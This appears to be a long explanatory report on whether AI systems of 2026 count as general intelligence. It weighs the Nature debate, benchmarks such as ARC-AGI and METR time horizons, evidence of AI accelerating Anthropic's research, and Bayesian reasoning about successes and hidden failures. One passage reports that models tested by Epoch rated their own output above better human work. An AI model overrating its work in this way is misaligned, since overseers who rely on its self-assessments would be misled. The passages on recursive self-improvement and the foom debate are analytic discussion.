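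Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser in September 2026 that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. People's other abilities don't depend on language in this way, since brain damage can take away someone's speech and leave them able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. He replies that language models don't divide language from reasoning so cleanly. That seems a fair answer, since the human brain isn't the only possible design, but it also means that we can't use human fluency to judge what a fluent machine can do.

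Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, two veterans of AGI research, were less impressed by the models of 2026. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet, which is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning. Goertzel said that GPT-6 Astra only did things he could have done himself, though it did them faster. This is an odd complaint if AGI means matching a person, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can do would meet that standard.

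### The argument in Nature

In February 2026, *Nature* published a more careful version of the claim. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues answered that it does. They work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science.

They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they then reject some requirements that they think people tacitly add, saying that a generally intelligent system needn't be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass humans. No individual person is perfect or knows every subject either.

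The rest of the case is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. If a stranger on a train can discuss tax law, fix a crossword and suggest what is wrong with a recipe, the other passengers conclude that the stranger is intelligent without examining the stranger's brain. Chen and colleagues, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, say that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", and that the same applies to machines.

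Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had reached the first two tiers but not the third. Since then, Levent Alpöge has used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so their evidence now looks stronger, at least in mathematics.

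They answer many objections, mostly by asking whether people would pass the same test. Language models make things up, but people have false memories. The models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesizer. The models learn slowly, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who reached it in a year. That last answer works only if intelligence means what someone can do now, rather than how quickly they can learn something new.

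Some critics reject the inference. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that a big enough lookup table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. He also argued that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available information, including how the machine came about. Shoppers can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but if they knew a nearby factory made convincing fakes, they would be right to look harder.

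Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't define intelligence, but Chen and colleagues use it as evidence, and for that purpose it matters that the lookup table is impossible to build. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible conversations of 100 words, and only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that copes with new conversations must therefore be doing something cleverer than looking them up. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes the disputed point, that language models are unintelligent.

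In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that intelligence is the only available explanation for what people do, because nobody fully understands how human minds work. For what language models do, Vannacci considers another explanation sufficient, namely that engineers built them to predict text. But this explains how the models came to be, not how one of them finds a particular proof. By the same reasoning, a complete explanation of how neurons produce speech would show that people aren't intelligent.

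### Where the two sides disagree

Nature also published a short response by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI, rely too much on test scores, and ignore how the models produce their answers.

Some of this is a disagreement about facts. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say that models often do well on tests and then fail in real settings that differ only a little. They cite medical research in which models became unstable after minor changes and kept answering correctly even when key information was missing, which suggests that they were using clues in the questions. Similarly, METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed an automatic test. A person with the same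 pass rate would be much more employable. But the other half was acceptable, and these shares can change with the next model.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of companies see meaningful returns. The estimate is only a forecast. Low returns are also weak evidence about a machine's intelligence, because the history of radiology suggests that hospitals and companies can be slow to benefit even from a machine that works well.

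How models produce their answers is also partly a factual question. The critics describe an experiment in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently anyway. This is a real defect, but it is also a difference in behaviour that a better test would catch. The critics also cite a 1964 study in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they hadn't seen before. Nobody concluded from this that pigeons can reason abstractly. But the case for language models depends on the range of things they can do, and the pigeons showed only one ability.

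Part of the dispute is about what the word "intelligent" means. If two systems behaved identically in every situation anyone could devise, and critics still called only one of them intelligent, no experiment could settle the disagreement. Whether AGI has to include physical skill is also a question of definition. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it biased to expect the human abilities that involve movement.

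The history of the term "AGI" only partly supports the charge that defining it as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks" changes its meaning. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say that the term originally stood for flexible competence and the ability to cope with novelty, which fits the book that Goertzel put together. But Mark Gubrud had already used the term in 1997 for AI that could replace a human mind in almost any operation that needs one, which is quite close to "almost all cognitive tasks".

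### Who is moving the goalposts?

Chen and colleagues also accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. When machines succeed at something that was supposed to require real intelligence, the sceptics decide that it didn't and name something else. Musser agrees that the field did this for decades, after chess, Go and chatbots, but he says the AI laboratories are now doing the opposite by trying to erase the line between machine and human. Sceptics make the same accusation against the other camp. Hanna and Bender's podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) called Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay "a maze of hype and moving goalposts".

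It is sometimes right to change the test for general intelligence. Deep Blue played great chess but could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a bad test.

A sceptic who has named five abilities that machines will never have, and has seen machines acquire all five, may still be right about a sixth. But other people should trust the sceptic's judgment of what machines can't do less than they did before. The same goes for the judgment of an enthusiast who has announced AGI five times. A fair test is one that both accept before they know the result.

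### AI that speeds up AI research

An application could also bring general AI closer without resembling it. If a coding tool lets researchers build the next model sooner, and that model is a better coding tool, each model could speed up the development of the next. This is called recursive self-improvement, and it only requires the tool to be good at the work of developing AI.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR's researchers saw internal surveys, figures on computing power and test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure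 were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). He notes that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably have missed the change. He also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation.

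METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that number very uncertain. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of twice the old rate. The models mostly work as assistants. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had found AI unable to make the most important contributions to training on its own.

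Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the findings harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. The evidence was hard to interpret even with full access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

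The index may also exaggerate the improvement in other tasks, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher, an acceleration of 1.9 times shrinks to about 1.6 times. On the other hand, METR thinks it may have underestimated the effect if AI soon takes over more of the research.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, with good reason. In a trial reported by METR (2025), software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

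Counting code is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors add eight times as much code per day as before AI. That doesn't mean they do eight times as much research, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and think about the results. METR (2026) considers two explanations for the increase. Coding may have become at least 23 times as fast while other work holds researchers back, so the extra code has little value. Or coding may have sped up less, and each extra piece of code is valuable. Under standard economic assumptions, METR's Thomas Kwa calculates that individual researchers have more than doubled their output in either case.

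A huge gain in coding speed can become a modest gain overall. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of the week writing code and 40% on everything else. If coding becomes 23 times as fast, a week's work takes about 43% of a week, so the researcher gets through 2.3 times as much. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would get through only 2.5 times as much.

AI that helps with AI research will make progress accelerate only if it speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months. If each improvement doubles the speed of research, and the next one needs one and a half times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each improvement makes research only 50% faster, and the next one needs twice as much work, the second takes 16 months and the third about 21, so progress slows down even though AI is still speeding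 up research.

Faster research would also be of limited use if present methods can't lead to general AI. Researchers would only reach the limit sooner, just as climbing faster wouldn't get the monkey in Stuart Dreyfus's analogy to the moon. But researchers can use the same tools to look for other methods. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

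## How general are the systems of 2026?

The leading AI models of late 2026 can do many more kinds of task than those of a year earlier, but their abilities are still very uneven. They work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person needs, and can finish some programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days. Yet they miss a few questions that almost anybody could answer, and do worse than people at work that depends on judgement. The apparent size of these gaps depends partly on how the testers chose their questions and on what the developers knew about the tests when they trained the models.

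### Ten abilities, scored separately

The most direct way to measure breadth is to list the main human mental abilities and test each one. Hendrycks, Bengio and colleagues did this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the source of the 27% score for GPT-4 and the 57% score for GPT-5. Their list comes from a theory that psychologists built by studying which test results tend to correlate in people. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so a system can't make up for a missing ability by being superhuman at another.

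| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

On the tests in "A Definition of AGI", GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. A language model's weights don't change while people use it, so it won't remember tomorrow what a user taught it today unless other software saved a note. "A Definition of AGI" compares this to amnesia and warns that a system that scored 90% overall could still be badly handicapped if it lacked this ability.

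A total near 100% would mean that a system could match a well-educated adult on tests of all ten abilities, but not necessarily that it could hold down a job. The researchers left out physical skill. The equal weights are a bit arbitrary, since nobody knows whether hearing matters as much as reasoning. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its scores of 7 for reasoning and 4 for vision are probably too low for the models that have replaced it.

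### Puzzles the model has never seen

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new from very little experience. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to come close, with 87.5% in December 2024. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 98.5%, according to the results table on the website of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests.

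ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules harder. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, but up to ten people tried each one, so a typical person couldn't necessarily solve them all. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's yearly contest on this version rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which wasn't a contest entry, has scored 95.8%.

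The third version, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which a player has to explore and work out even the goal. For each level, the scorers divide the number of actions that a good human player needed by the number that the AI needed, and square the result. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that needed 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needed 100 gets 1%. An AI that beats the person gets no bonus. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained these rules at the launch, when people had solved all 135 games and every leading model scored below 0.4%.

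The early failures looked fairly deep. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's study of 160 runs by two leading models that spring. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth step that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to aim the bucket before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout. Then Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra almost finished the test in September.

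| Model, 2026 | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard set-up still lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other set-up also condenses the record when it gets too long. The standard scores are better for comparing companies' models, because all the models are tested under the same conditions. But people don't lose their train of thought after every move, so the higher scores are a better guide to what the systems can do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers but rules out software written for the test. With such software, an earlier Claude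 model once scored 97% on a game that the software's developers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

GPT-6 Astra was also efficient by human standards. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with the median person who completed each level, an easier standard than the one The Decoder described. Astra used fewer actions than that person on 96% of the levels. The median excludes people who gave up, so the public as a whole did worse. But Astra was expensive to run. Its near-perfect run cost about $19,000, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

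A high score on one kind of puzzle can be a poor predictor of performance on another. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 96.5% on the first version of ARC Prize's test, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. The best models now do well on all three, which is much stronger evidence of generality than a high score on any one of them, at least in closed worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version early in 2027 to test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

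### Getting easy questions right every time

Most benchmarks measure how hard a problem a model can solve. Kelly and colleagues at Google instead tested models on questions that people find easy. Their benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), has 544 questions, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The best five of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the question.

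A model that answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try would get all of five tries right on 97% of the questions if it always failed the same ones, but on only about 86% if its mistakes were random. The drop Kelly and colleagues found therefore suggests that many of the failures are random or depend on small details of the question, rather than coming from fixed blind spots. In some ways this is worse for users, who could learn to avoid a fixed blind spot.

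A perfect score for consistency would show that a model had no common weakness on simple questions of these kinds, but not that it could do anything difficult. Harder work needs consistency too. On a test of finding and using figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. That figure reflects difficulty as well as inconsistency, because questions the model never gets right also lower it.

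### How long a task can a model finish?

METR measures models by their time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have the models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fit a curve of success rate against task length and find the length at which it crosses 50%.

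In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a time horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is roughly five doublings in 20 months, although the comparison is inexact because the tasks changed.

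People often take a horizon of 27 hours to mean that a model works for 27 hours, when it may finish much sooner, or that it can do half of any job. A 50% success rate is also low for a worker. If a project had ten such tasks in a row, and nobody caught the failures, a model would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. METR also reports horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it doesn't report a horizon for 99% because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

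The estimates for the longest tasks have been very uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The tasks are also tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin discusses differences that METR itself listed in 2025: a computer could score every task, no task involved other people or agents, few required using a limited resource sparingly, and few had a heavy penalty for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the measurements are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that can do a three-day programming task half the time is plainly more useful than one that can manage an hour. Still, it is fair to doubt that the 27-hour figure applies outside the test.

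### Trials on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents could finish, without help, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. On this work, the task length at which the agents succeed half the time is therefore at most a few hours, perhaps a tenth of METR's figure.

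In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such data as proof that forecasts built on METR's chart are badly misleading, and argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He seems to be right about the gap, but OpenAI's figures are also improving quickly. In March its agents finished 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks about twice as long, so the length of task they could finish at a given rate more than doubled in seven months.

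*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks drawn from its own work. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against the standard they would expect from an employee, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the index did not reflect a large difference in how useful they were to Epoch.

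The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to have models check each other. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. A model that met Epoch's standard throughout could do a good deal of research on AI, but a hospital or a law firm couldn't judge from that whether to use it.

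Two other tests cover more occupations. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of the projects when the test came out, and on 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives models up to eight hours in a simulated workplace. In one assignment, a private equity deal, they have to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the work across eleven fields, and nearly all models scored zero in finance and law (Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*). A draft that scores zero can still save a lawyer some time.

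### Why models are so uneven

The best explanation for this unevenness is that models improve fastest where a computer can check their answers. Developers let a model attempt a problem many times and reinforce whatever led to success, which requires a quick and reliable test of success. Mathematics and programming have such a test, but choosing a good direction for a research project doesn't. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and don't need many new ideas.

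METR's November tests fit this explanation. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So a model may be able to help prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years and still be worse than a person at telling a good argument from a bad one. OpenAI's figures fit the explanation less well, because code is supposed to be its agents' strength. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

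Results on vision are mixed. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. But *FlowBench* (2026), which tests models and people on distances and positions in a scene after something in it moves, found that GPT-6 Astra beat people in every category of question about real scenes. In judging whether objects were within a certain distance, Astra was right 86% of the time and people 71%. People tended to answer as if nothing had moved. They still did better than all the untuned models on simulated scenes. These comparisons are rough because the people and the models answered different selections of questions. Models probably see some things better than people do but still make visual mistakes that people rarely would.

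Within a single puzzle game, GPT-6 Astra learned from experience faster than most people, but models have looked weaker over longer stretches. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and reported that they struggled to improve with practice. This result predates the autumn releases, so it may be out of date.

Developers can partly make up for the missing memory with software. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won first prize for papers in the 2026 ARC contest, gave a model a full record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. This helps, but people don't get good at a job in quite the same way. A note can remind a model that a client hates long emails, but it is less clear that a thousand notes could replace a year of practice, and none of these tests lasts long enough to find out.

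Several gaps that sceptics could point to in late 2025 have closed or narrowed. Models have nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, even though the ARC Prize Foundation previewed the latter in the summer of 2025 and released it in full only in March. Robotics may be the next gap to narrow. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks for which it was never explicitly trained, and that it beat most specialized systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot (Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). If that holds up outside simulation, it is the sort of transfer that Gato mostly failed to show. Ethan Mollick, quoted in the same post, describes the model as "jagged AGI".

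### Two ways a benchmark can mislead

Some of the unevenness comes from the tests. Suppose a model gets one simple question in 1,000 wrong. A tester who tries 100,000 such questions will find about 100 failures and could publish them as a benchmark on which the model scores zero. Each question would be fair, but the score would be badly misleading about how the model handles simple questions in general. Humanity's First Exam is much less extreme, partly because it includes questions that at least one model failed, not only questions that every tested model failed. Its results are good evidence that certain weaknesses exist, but they probably overstate how often people would encounter those weaknesses in ordinary use.

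Training toward a test causes the opposite mistake. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, nearly quadrupled the record on that test. Guanghan Ning then ran it on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it roughly tied with two other models and improved on its predecessor by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined its rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports Ning's view that this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though the Witness results can't establish what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize credited better reasoning, and both explanations may be partly right.

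Companies can raise their models' measured time horizons without cheating. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's longer tasks at the time were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning jobs, which companies were already training their models to do for commercial reasons. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon considerably. Such training produces real skill, but the resulting trend may not apply to work the models weren't trained on.

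A bad set-up can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of simple games, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. OpenAI found that the test was discarding the model's reasoning after every action, and that changing two settings tripled its scores (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

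Tasks that somebody needed done anyway avoid much of this trouble, because nobody chose them to make a model fail or had a chance to train one on them. Epoch's trial and OpenAI's records of its own research come closest to using such tasks. But these tasks are slow and expensive to grade, and the people who run such trials are mostly AI researchers, so we know far more about how well models do AI research than about how well they would do other work, such as running a school.

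## How much should one new application change an estimate?

One new application should usually change an estimate about general AI only a little, because the application would probably have succeeded whether or not present methods can lead to general AI. A success deserves more weight if it would have been much less likely in a world where those methods can't. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the change and shows why ten successes can be almost conclusive or worth hardly more than one.

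### The calculation

The arithmetic needs a hypothesis that will turn out clearly true or false. "Deep learning is the path to AGI" is too vague. A better hypothesis is that present deep-learning methods, scaled up without a further conceptual breakthrough, will by the end of 2035 yield a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, which is Shane Legg's standard for minimal AGI. For the outcome to be clear, people would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a breakthrough. They might decide that better tools for a language model don't count, but that a new way of learning permanently from experience does.

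Suppose someone gives this hypothesis a 20% chance. In odds, that is 1 to 4, or one chance of being true for every four of being false. An observation's likelihood ratio is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. If the hypothesis is true, a deep network has a 90% chance of mastering the next field that researchers try it on. If the hypothesis is false, the chance is still 60%, because a method can be very useful without leading to general AI. A success therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds from 1:4 (20%) to 1.5:4 (about 27%). A failure has a 10% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so it divides the odds by four.

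| What happens, starting from 20% | Odds multiplied by | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 1.5 | 27% |
| One success, then one failure | 0.375 | 9% |
| Ten independent successes | 58 | 94% |
| Ten successes that could only happen together | 1.5 | 27% |
| Ten independent successes and three failures | 0.9 | 18% |

People often give only one of the two probabilities in the ratio. Someone who says "this is exactly what we would see if AGI were close" has given the 90% chance of seeing the application if AGI is close, but not the 60% chance of seeing it if AGI is not close. If the second probability were also 90%, the estimate would stay at 20%.

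The result also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who starts at 2% rises only to 3% after one success and to 54% after ten independent successes, compared with 94% for someone who started higher. Two people can therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about AGI.

This calculation treats an application only as evidence. A product may still bring general AI closer by paying for later research, even if its success was certain from the start.

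### Ten successes with one cause

The table's figures apply only if successes are independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one success doesn't change the chance of the next. Deep learning successes rarely meet this condition, because many come from the same chips, the same network design or even the same model. After the first success, the others may be likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. If each of the next nine has a 98% chance when the hypothesis is true and a 96% chance when it is false, all ten together raise the estimate from 20% to only 31%.

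OpenAI's mathematical release of October 2026 is an extreme case. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, and nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Multiplying the odds of AGI by 1.5 for each group would produce virtual certainty, which is absurd because one very capable model explains the whole batch.

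The variety of the results still matters, because a model that solved only number theory problems might be good only at number theory. This one also produced results in geometry, quantum computing and the theory of algorithms, so a narrow skill is a much less plausible explanation. However, a 373rd group of theorems would add almost no evidence about whether the model can run a project or teach a class.

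### Failures that stay hidden

In the illustration, one failure cancels more than three successes. A laboratory that announces ten independent successes but does not report three failures could lead readers to an estimate of 94% when the full record supports 18%. McGreivy and Hakim's survey of fluid simulation, in which almost no abstracts mentioned a negative result, suggests that this worry is realistic.

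In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on attempted problems along with the proofs, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model tried about 4,000. That is roughly one success for every 11 problems if one counts groups of results, or one for every six if one counts manuscripts.

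Even a capable system may solve few of the problems that have defeated everyone else. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving a given open problem if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. One success multiplies the odds by five, while one failure lowers them by only about 4%, but the failures add up. A reader who starts at 20% and hears only about one success would move to 56%. If the laboratory had tried 100 such problems independently and failed on the other 99, the estimate should instead fall to about 2%, because one success in 100 is the rate expected if the hypothesis is false.

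Researchers can make failures visible by choosing the problems in advance. Epoch AI (2026) did this with a list of 68 notable Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom helped to choose. Anyone can now see which of them remain unsolved, even if no company discusses them. Bloom estimated that AI had solved perhaps three to five Erdős problems of that calibre by August 2026.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

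In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a version of its Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued years earlier about whether a single AI project could improve so quickly that it outstripped the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". The foom hypothesis differs from the one about 2035, but the same arithmetic applies.

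Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson held that an AI system's strength should come mostly from accumulated knowledge of its field and from specialized parts that many companies supply. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman after three days without human games to learn from or hand-made features, so it did not need centuries of human Go knowledge. It also used one network where the earlier AlphaGo had used two. Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but wrote that if progress had to be slow and specific to each field, the situation "should not look like this".

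Hanson didn't dispute what AlphaGo Zero had done, but he replied that it was one more of the simple, general tools that computer scientists had long used to beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He thought broad ability would take a complicated combination of many tools. He had argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that an earlier version of AlphaGo had about the range of an ordinary software product, and that small teams do sometimes make big leaps with a single product. A general AI, he argued, would need something like the range of a national economy, where any one innovation matters much less.

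So the two men mainly disagreed about one number, the probability of a program like AlphaGo Zero if Hanson was right. Suppose that the probability was 10% if Yudkowsky was right. If it was only 2% on Hanson's view, the program multiplied the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by five, which would take someone from 20% to 56%. If it was 9% on Hanson's view, the same person should go to 22%. (These numbers are invented too. Neither man gave any.)

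The 10% is deliberately low because Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. These mistakes are embarrassing for a forecaster, but they don't refute his argument, because an event that was unlikely under one hypothesis can still support it if the event was even less likely under the rival hypothesis.

Hanson asked people on Yudkowsky's side to collect data on many software projects and show that some kinds of AI produce bigger and more general leaps than other software does. Counting such leaps would give a rough idea of how surprising AlphaGo Zero should have been. The data would also cover years without leaps, which matter because anyone who raises an estimate after each leap has to lower it slightly when no leap comes. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of single innovations that greatly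 improved a system could change his mind.

Language models have since provided better evidence than a Go program could. A fairly simple design turned out to support translation, programming and mathematical proof, which favours Yudkowsky's view that broad ability doesn't need many specialized parts. But Hanson has so far been closer to right about whether one project would leave everyone else behind, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still close competitors at the end of 2026.

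### Questions to ask about a new result

Before changing an estimate, it helps to ask five questions:

- Did the same system also succeed at other things?
- How much did people build by hand?
- Did informed people expect success anyway?
- Was the test new to the system?
- Does the skill carry over to other tasks?

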